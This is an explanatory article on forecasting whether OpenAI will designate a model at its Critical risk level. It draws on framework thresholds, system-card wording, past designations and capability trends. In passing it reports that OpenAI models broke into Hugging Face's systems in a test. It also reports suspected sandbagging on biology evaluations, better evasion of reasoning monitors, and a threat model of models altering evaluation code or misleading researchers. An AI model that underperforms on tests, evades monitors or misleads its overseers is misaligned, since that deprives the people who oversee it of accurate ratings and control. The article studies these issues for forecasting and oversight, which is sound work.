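# Forecasting whether an AI lab will reach its top risk level: combining capability trends, current ratings and the record of past crossings

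## What is being forecast, and who decides whether it has happened?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish two kinds of document about the models' dangers. A safety framework sets out the lab's own risk levels and the safeguards that each level requires. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the lab's safety tests and the risk levels it gave the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an early framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, at least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year.

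A lab's announcement of a risk level is easier to forecast than the danger itself because the announcement has a date and a text. On Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities for future events, several questions concern whether or when OpenAI will report a given level. A forecaster working on 10 July 2026 might have wanted the probability that OpenAI would announce a model at Critical, its top risk level, in cybersecurity by 31 December. On 9 July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had treated its newest models as High, one level lower. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that a model called Astra met the Critical threshold, so the answer was yes. How confident the forecaster should have been in July depends first on what the levels mean.

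### High and Critical

The framework in force that July was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

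Each category has two levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical covers those that open a new route with no ready precedent. The 2025 version dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", which had played no part in practice. A threshold is the written description of the capability that places a model at a level.

| Category | High | Critical |
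|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | With tools, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human help; or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
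| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat unaided |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent; or by a generational model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

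A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

A model can reach the Critical threshold for cyber by meeting either of two tests. The first is demanding because it requires exploits of every severity, in many hardened systems, without human involvement, but OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or which ones count as "hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, describes the High cyber threshold as "pretty vague" and Critical as sounding extremely high. Vague wording leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies a threshold, and it makes a high threshold hard to place on any external scale. The second test for Critical in self-improvement requires several months of sustained acceleration, so a designation based on that test alone would come months after the acceleration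 began.

Other labs define their risk levels differently, so a forecast about one lab's top level cannot simply be applied to another's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for help with novel ones, CB-2, which is the closer match to OpenAI's Critical level in biology. Its threshold for AI research and development concerns a dramatic speeding-up of AI progress, which is also closer to OpenAI's Critical than to High. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", meaning capabilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the lab took no countermeasures. Despite the name, these levels are not necessarily equivalent to OpenAI's Critical. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions in September 2025 to single out the threats that warrant the strictest governance, and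 on 17 April 2026 the lab added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

### Who decides

OpenAI decides whether one of its models has reached a level. Before a release, the company runs automated tests and compares the results with "indicative thresholds", which are scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, which may bring in outside testers. The company's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board. The decision does not depend on scores alone, since OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

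A forecast can be about a crossing or a designation. A crossing happens when a model has the capability that a threshold describes, whether or not anyone has said so. A designation is a lab's public statement that a model is at a given level, or that the lab is treating it as though it were. Forecasting questions are usually about designations.

A model can cross a threshold without receiving the designation. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later. The framework also covers some systems that the company uses only internally, but the promise to publish results applies to "major deployments", so a capable model could remain internal for a while with no public rating.

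In a precautionary designation, a lab places a model at a risk level because it cannot rule that level out, even though it has not shown that the model reached it. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists three cases, all concerning biological or related weapons: Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In each case, the lab added protections although it could not prove that the model posed the risk.

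The lab that makes the decision also bears the consequences. If OpenAI rates a model Critical, its 2025 framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This gives OpenAI a reason to read "many hardened systems" narrowly. It also has reasons to declare a crossing early, such as its reputation for candour and its exposure if something goes wrong, and it did designate Astra after delaying parts of the model's development. These incentives do not show that any rating is wrong, but a forecaster has to predict an interested party's decision as well as the model's capabilities.

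Outsiders may disagree with the party that decides without changing the answer to the question. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. Some doubted that OpenAI had properly put in place the protections against misaligned models that its framework links to High cyber capability. OpenAI had disputed a similar claim in February, saying the framework did not require those protections in that case. Its published cyber rating was still High on the day of the article, so a question about a designation would have stayed open.

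### The anatomy of a question

A forecast of a designation depends on how the question is worded. In December 2024, a survey about AI in 2025 asked forecasters on Metaculus whether OpenAI would report, as of 31 December 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN". The community forecast for this question, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), stood at 40% when nine people had answered. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the survey's results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

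The lab is OpenAI, and the words "reported by" make this a question about a designation. The level is "High or higher", so a Critical designation would also count. The date is clear, but the category is less stable. CBRN, the category in the 2023 framework, stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Four months after the question opened, OpenAI replaced that framework with version 2, which tracks biological and chemical capability but treats nuclear and radiological capability only as a subject of research. "Pre-mitigation score", another term from 2023, means a rating of the model before the lab adds safeguards. Version 2 has a near equivalent, since OpenAI runs its capability tests on a variant that almost never refuses, but the company no longer publishes a score under that name. The headline wording doesn't settle whether a High rating in biology counts, though a sensible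 judge would probably accept one.

The question also leaves open whether a precautionary designation counts. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" one of its models as High in the biological and chemical domain. On a strict reading, the answer could be no, because treating a model as High is different from reporting that it scored High. On a looser reading, the answer is yes, because OpenAI's statement is a report that puts a model at High. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the technology could give very different probabilities because they interpreted the wording differently.

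Later questions have the same problem. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) is about when OpenAI will "first report that an AI system has achieved" High or Critical. "Achieved" is stronger than "treated as", the phrase OpenAI later used to describe the High rating of its first High cyber model, from February 2026.

By contrast, Mantic's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, a copy of a question from the prediction market Manifold, is about a crossing. Its writer fixed the definitions at those of 19 December 2023 and promised to pick a winner once at least 90% confident that some system, including one still in training or testing, had met one of them. Models that would be High without their safeguards also count. The outcome therefore depends on one person's judgement rather than on what a lab chooses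 to announce.

For the July 2026 case, the same reading gives two candidate dates. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra and was tightening security around the model. On 1 September, it stated that it believed Astra met the threshold and called it the first model it was designating at that level. The difference doesn't matter if the deadline is 31 December, but with a deadline of 31 August the answer would have depended on whether "cannot rule out", together with stricter controls, amounts to a designation. A careful question-writer states beforehand whether "treating as" and "cannot rule out" count.

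A lab can also change its rules while a question is open. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The September announcement still used the two-part threshold from 2025, but if the rewrite had raised, split or renamed the level, it could have become unclear what a question about "Critical" referred to.

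### Three kinds of evidence

A forecaster in July 2026 could draw mainly on capability trends, current ratings and the record of past crossings. A trend is a series of capability measurements over time, extended into the future. One example is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Groups outside the lab can measure it, and it doesn't depend on anyone announcing anything. But the trend doesn't show where OpenAI's threshold lies, so somebody has to argue that a certain score corresponds to "many hardened systems".

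The rating is the level that the latest system card gives a lab's models in one category. The body that will make the next designation assigns it using the threshold in question, an advantage no outside measurement has. But the rating is a judgement about particular models on a particular date. The 9 July card rated GPT-5.6 High and did not cover Astra, the model that mattered.

The record is the dated list of past designations. It reflects everything that has to happen before an announcement, including testing, internal argument and the lab's willingness to publish, but it is short. As of 10 July 2026, OpenAI had never designated any model Critical, so forecasters had to use moves up to levels below Critical or designations by other labs. Because the list is so short, the absence of a Critical designation is only weak evidence that one is unlikely.

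### Outside and inside views

Using the record in this way is an old idea in the psychology of judgement. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished the particulars of a case from information about how similar cases had turned out, and argued that people neglect the second. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Their best-known illustration was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. A colleague who knew of comparable teams then recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later.

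For a risk level, the inside view starts from details about the lab, such as that its next model is in training, its cyber scores are climbing and its staff sound worried. The outside view starts from how often labs have moved up a level in a period of the same length, then adjusts for those details. The forecaster still has to choose which past cases to count. OpenAI's own upgrades, all labs' upgrades and upgrades to a top level alone will give different rates, and there is no rule for choosing the right set.

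Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, objected in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the term far beyond this meaning. They were using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts or crowds, suspicion of anything that sounds strange, and corrections for bias. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not support all of these methods, but calling them all "the outside view" makes each seem to have that support. He proposed dropping the phrase and naming the method. The loose usage is defensible, since most of these methods do check a forecaster's attachment to a good story. The objection matters in practice for risk levels, though, because someone who calls both a capability trend and a count of past designations "the outside view" may treat them as one argument, or as two results from the same reliable method, when they measure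 different things and fail in different ways. The term fits the count of past designations, but the capability trend is better called a trend.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

To combine such evidence, forecasters often turn probabilities into odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

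new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a Critical designation by the end of the year, and then the lab announces that it has paused some work on an unreleased model for security reasons. Suppose also, using invented figures, that such a pause would occur in 60% of cases where a designation follows and 10% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds of a designation rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%.

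The forecaster's starting probability still matters. With an initial 5% instead of 20%, the same announcement raises the forecast to only about 24%. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, as long as its ratio accounts for what the first already revealed. Evidence that is equally common whether or not a designation follows has a ratio of 1 and should not move the forecast, however striking it looks. News that a lab's new flagship has beaten its predecessor on some benchmark has a ratio close to 1, since nearly every flagship does so.

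## What does a lab's current rating say?

Two models at the same risk level can be at very different distances from the next one, so how much a lab's rating should change a forecast depends on what the lab did before assigning it and on the words the lab used.

### From test scores to a level

Some tests cover a step that any model at a given level must manage, so a model that fails is probably below that level, while a model that passes might be at it. Passing a test that comes closer to the capability the threshold describes is stronger evidence that a model has reached the level. OpenAI seems to divide its self-improvement tests this way. Its labels for them, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, are "Initial Stage" and "Secondary Stage". In one initial test, the model has to identify why an experiment failed from its code and logs. In one secondary test,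 it has to train and refine a machine learning model, which is closer to doing research.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) groups tests by the risk level they bear on. Biology has one group for High and another for Critical, cybersecurity has a group for Critical only, and self-improvement has one for High only. Even without the scores, this grouping shows which levels OpenAI thought were in question in each category. When a lab starts to report tests for a higher level, it has begun to think that level needs checking, so a new group of tests is itself a small piece of evidence.

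Labs use expert judgement as well as test scores, and it can change their view quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached that conclusion overnight, based on expert assessments and internal test results from "the past few days".

Outside evaluators also work to a short timetable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one assessment of biological risk. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

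The Safety Advisory Group has no formula for weighing this evidence, so OpenAI's exact wording can be more informative than the level alone.

### Four wordings

"Does not reach" means the lab claims enough evidence to place the model below a level, but the model could be nowhere near the threshold or just short of it. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, did not reach High in cybersecurity, and added that it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It also wrote that the model did not reach High in self-improvement, but added no such forecast. Both ratings used the same wording, but the forecast showed that the cybersecurity threshold was close.

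"Cannot rule out" is the usual wording of a precautionary designation. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), for example, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but that it could not rule this out. The phrase usually means that a model is near the threshold, but it can also mean that the lab's tests are too weak to rule out much.

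When a lab says it treats a model as High, it is describing which safeguards it applies, and may not be reporting whether the model met the High threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution and switched on the safeguards for that level. A lab can keep using the phrase for later models when the evidence has become much stronger, so a model treated as High might be slightly below the High threshold or slightly below Critical.

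When a lab says a model "meets" a threshold, it has found that the model is at or above it. In November, for example, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The word doesn't show how far above the threshold a model is, so a model that meets High could still be a long way from Critical.

The table compares the ratings side by side to make these differences clearer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity in September, came between the last two rows.

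| Model and date | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Does not reach High, but OpenAI expects models to do so soon | Treated as High | Does not reach High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Treated as High because OpenAI cannot rule it out | Treated as High | Does not reach High |
| GPT-5.6, 9 July 2026 | Treated as High; does not reach Critical | Treated as High | Does not reach High |
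| GPT-6.2, 17 November 2026 | Meets Critical | Meets High | Astra meets High; Sol does not |

The level in biology is High in every row, but by November OpenAI had moved from treating its models as High to finding that they were High. A forecaster who recorded only the levels would miss this change.

### The rating on 9 July

The forecaster in the running case had the GPT-5.6 card, which was one day old. It covered three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI called them "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability" but said they did not reach Critical. Its reason was that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in testing, could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

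This reason closely matches the threshold. A full attack on hardened targets is one of the two ways to reach Critical, and producing only pieces of exploits doesn't meet the other. The forecaster therefore knew that OpenAI's best rated models had some components of a Critical capability but could not combine them. That is much more informative than "High", though it doesn't show how long the remaining step would take.

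OpenAI also judged the models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and warned that this opportunity for defenders might narrow as offensive capabilities improved. But the card's introduction had no sentence like December's about crossing the next threshold soon. A forecaster comparing the two cards could reasonably have taken the omission as mild evidence that Critical was not imminent, and would have been misled. A lab may have commercial or security reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased model, so its silence should count for less than a warning.

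In August, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and gave them the same ratings as in July, although it was assessing Astra for Critical capability that month.

### The GPT-6.2 ratings in detail

OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for complex projects and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. Both meet the Critical level in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports results from an internal test that used flaws in Google's Chrome browser and in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code (any instructions the attacker chooses) on the target computer in 53.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 50.5%, and GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, in 31.5%.

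The flaws in that test became public between June and August 2026, so the test measured how well a model exploits known flaws. The Critical threshold also requires a model to find unknown ones. The evidence on that came from an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, in which GPT-6.2 Astra discovered and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI still decided that both models met Critical, so it evidently does not require success against every hardened target.

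In self-improvement, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met High and GPT-6.2 Sol did not. thezvi quotes its descriptions of five tests:

- Internal Research Debugging, the initial-stage test with failed experiments.
- KernelGen 1P, also initial-stage, in which the model writes a small program that must run a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.
- NanoGPT, a secondary-stage test in which the model tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
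- PostTrainBench Lite, also secondary-stage, in which it improves an existing language model at a task through further training, on a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- MLE-Bench Revised, the secondary-stage test with machine learning competitions, which OpenAI scores on data the model has not seen and ranks against reference solutions.

Mowshowitz called the NanoGPT result "a huge jump" and took it as a sign of how quickly a model goes from giving little help to giving a lot once it is capable enough. He thought the five tests didn't give a great picture by themselves but were good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

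That experience matters because the threshold concerns a model's effect on OpenAI's whole research staff. The speedup of a training run is a precise but much narrower measure, and someone has to judge whether gains on five such tasks would add up to that effect. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying "externally", so a model used only inside the company could have reached that level earlier.

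### Biology, where the evaluators disagreed

The biology results are harder to interpret. According to thezvi, scores fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on the High-level tests but rose slightly overall on the Critical-level tests. So on OpenAI's own evidence, GPT-6.2 Astra was barely closer to the top risk level than GPT-6 Astra.

Outside evaluators gave conflicting accounts of the model. Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". Two experts whom Mowshowitz calls leaders in the field judged the model weak overall at coming up with threats.

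One explanation is that the evaluators measured different abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Sequitur evaluation in which the model had to do as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it could unaided. Its tasks included modifying the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and designing a two-tier assessment to check its initial findings. A model could get much better at this work while getting only a little better at devising threats. The difference matters for the rating because a model can reach Critical in biology either through completing the full synthesis cycle unaided, which Sequitur's simulation mainly bears on, or through novel threats, which the experts' judgement mainly bears on.

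Mowshowitz prefers another explanation, that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and in effect held back, which researchers call sandbagging. He thought he saw signs of it in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some of the work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, which makes this possible. A suspicious model might also have had less reason to hold back with Sequitur's harmless organisms. But the pattern would look much the same if the model were better at laboratory procedure than at inventing threats, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology, though without much confidence.

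OpenAI is also trying new biology tests whose results do not yet correspond to any level. According to Turner, one called Bio-Probe uses 21 experimental results from seven academics, which the model cannot have memorised because they are unpublished. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI scores the methods' accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI classes both tests as exploratory, but they show what it thinks might matter beyond help with known threats.

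### What a single level hides

Each level covers a wide range. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, though it was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold and described GPT-5.6 as a meaningful step beyond earlier models. A forecaster who saw only the ratings would have seen no progress between February and July. The same problem now exists at the top of the scale, because OpenAI has no level above Critical. The Chrome results rose from 31.5% to 53.5% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the rating stayed the same, and thezvi suggests that OpenAI might need a higher level to test for.

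A threshold can also make similar models look very different. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold in self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not, yet they scored close together on a general capability index in OpenAI's card. Other tests showed substantial differences between them, so the threshold may be in a sensible place. But Sol's "does not reach" rating is no reason to think that it is far behind Astra.

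Test scores can fill in some of this detail if the tests are hard enough. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish it from a better model. While assessing Astra, OpenAI replaced a benchmark on which scores had reached 100% with a new one because of concerns about contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the problems or their answers in training. A perfect score can therefore come from memory rather than ability. The Chrome test reduces this risk by using recent flaws.

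GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the limit of an outside test, AISI's Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with no deliberately planted route to a break-in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model, completed none. The success rate does not separate the two Astras, but their costs differ. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

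A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does on a problem. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plotted results against reasoning effort instead of giving single figures. The upper end of such a curve is the better guide to whether a model has reached a threshold, because thresholds concern what a model can do at its best. Earlier ratings sometimes left out the strongest setting. For example, OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on the "pro" version of GPT-5, which uses extra computing power in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results a good proxy.

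A lab's stated expectations add detail to its rating. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High in biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High that summer. The December 2025 sentence about cybersecurity came seven weeks before the GPT-5.3-Codex card. Both warnings were accurate, but two cases are little evidence, and the warnings may help to bring about the designations. A lab that expects a crossing will find it harder to rule one out, and under a precautionary policy, being unable to rule one out is enough for a designation.

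In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" in biology. It is developing four representative scenarios to inform its threat analysis and safeguards. This wording is weaker than "in the near future", because it gives no date and a prudent lab would start such work early. Forecasters should also check whether the wording has changed since publication. thezvi reports that on launch day OpenAI softened a passage in the card's self-improvement section from roughly "this is coming" to "this might someday happen".

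### Self-certification and outside tests

Because OpenAI decides the level itself, its ratings are self-certified, and critics can fairly ask why anyone should rely on them.

Self-improvement ratings are the hardest for outsiders to check. Internal Research Debugging uses logs from OpenAI's own failed experiments, and KernelGen 1P uses an OpenAI chip, so nobody else can repeat these tests without the company's help. The threshold also refers to the productivity of OpenAI's researchers, which outsiders cannot observe. thezvi's account of the capability tests names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

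Models could also undermine later ratings. OpenAI's list of self-improvement threats includes the possibility that a model might alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. If models do more of a lab's research, they will also do more of the work behind its ratings. In some tests, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which makes such interference harder to catch.

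OpenAI has also given itself ratings that went against its own interests. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in one category and High in the other two, then tightened its cyber restrictions so much that, by its own account, the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the self-improvement finding "rather than dodging". This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes declare an inconvenient result. It doesn't show how often the company has decided the other way, because OpenAI makes no announcement when it reads a threshold narrowly and concludes that a model hasn't crossed it.

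Outside testing answers part of the criticism. AISI's Zero Energy results support OpenAI's ordering of its models, including the July judgement that GPT-5.6 could not carry out full attacks on hardened targets. The support is imperfect because a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials, and because the runs took place in a simulation with no security team trying to stop the attacker. Irregular's results showed no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while OpenAI's Chrome test showed a large one. A forecaster with only the lab's figures would have been too sure about the size of the gain.

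Outside testers can also find faults that the lab then fixes. SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra and found that an early version, with the system's biological filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request from the start.

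Many such findings concern safeguards, however, while a model's level depends on its capability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, when the best models refuse over 90%, and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio published this unflattering result while thanking OpenAI for the access, which is some evidence of independence. But the result shows how well the protections worked, so it is not a sign that the model was closer to Critical.

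OpenAI also decides who gets access and when, and it alone decides how much weight to give a result that disagrees with its own, as it did with Sequitur's findings on biology. Outside tests therefore help most in cybersecurity, where AISI and Irregular can have a model attack a system and see whether it succeeds. In self-improvement, a forecast of the next designation depends much more on what OpenAI concludes from using its own models.

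## What can a capability trend say about crossing a threshold?

A rating stays the same until the lab issues a new one, but outside groups can measure how AI models improve in the meantime. A forecaster who knew how far models were from a threshold and how fast they were approaching it could estimate when they would reach it. For cybersecurity, there are reasonable measurements of how fast models are improving, but none of how far they are from the threshold.

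### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then have a model attempt the same tasks several times and fit a curve to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

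chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as t increases, and T is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is T × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

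A horizon describes how hard a task a model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours.

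METR found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

AISI uses the same approach for cyberattacks, so its series is the most relevant one for the July 2026 forecast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports 80% horizons for tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. The horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either estimate implied. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

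To check whether a single model was responsible for the 4.7-month figure, AISI left out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The two groups used different tasks and found similar rates, which makes the speed fairly credible.

The current level was harder to establish because both groups were running out of hard tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI could tell the models apart only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without this cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. METR had a similar problem and warned from May 2026 that its measurements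 above 16 hours were unreliable. So in July a forecaster knew that the best public models were near or past the top of both scales, but not how far past.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but close to the earlier estimates.

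### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores 142.7, o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated at about the time that reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

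Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

The technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's trend, but it is not independent confirmation because the rule comes from models METR measured. The rule is still useful when a model is too capable for METR's tasks, because its ECI score can be used to estimate its horizon.

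This substitution needs care because Epoch revises its scores. One table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a 90% interval from 149 to 157, but a later page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, gives it 155. By Naam's rule, that three-point difference equals more than half a doubling, or over two months of progress. The later page lists 173 as the highest score of any model, and a forecaster should compare that figure only with others from the same edition.

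### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI published two series about its own models in November 2026. The July forecaster could not have used them, but they are relevant to questions that are still open, such as when OpenAI will announce a model at Critical in self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the share of real research tasks that its coding agents complete without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as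 the models improved. The figures would understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

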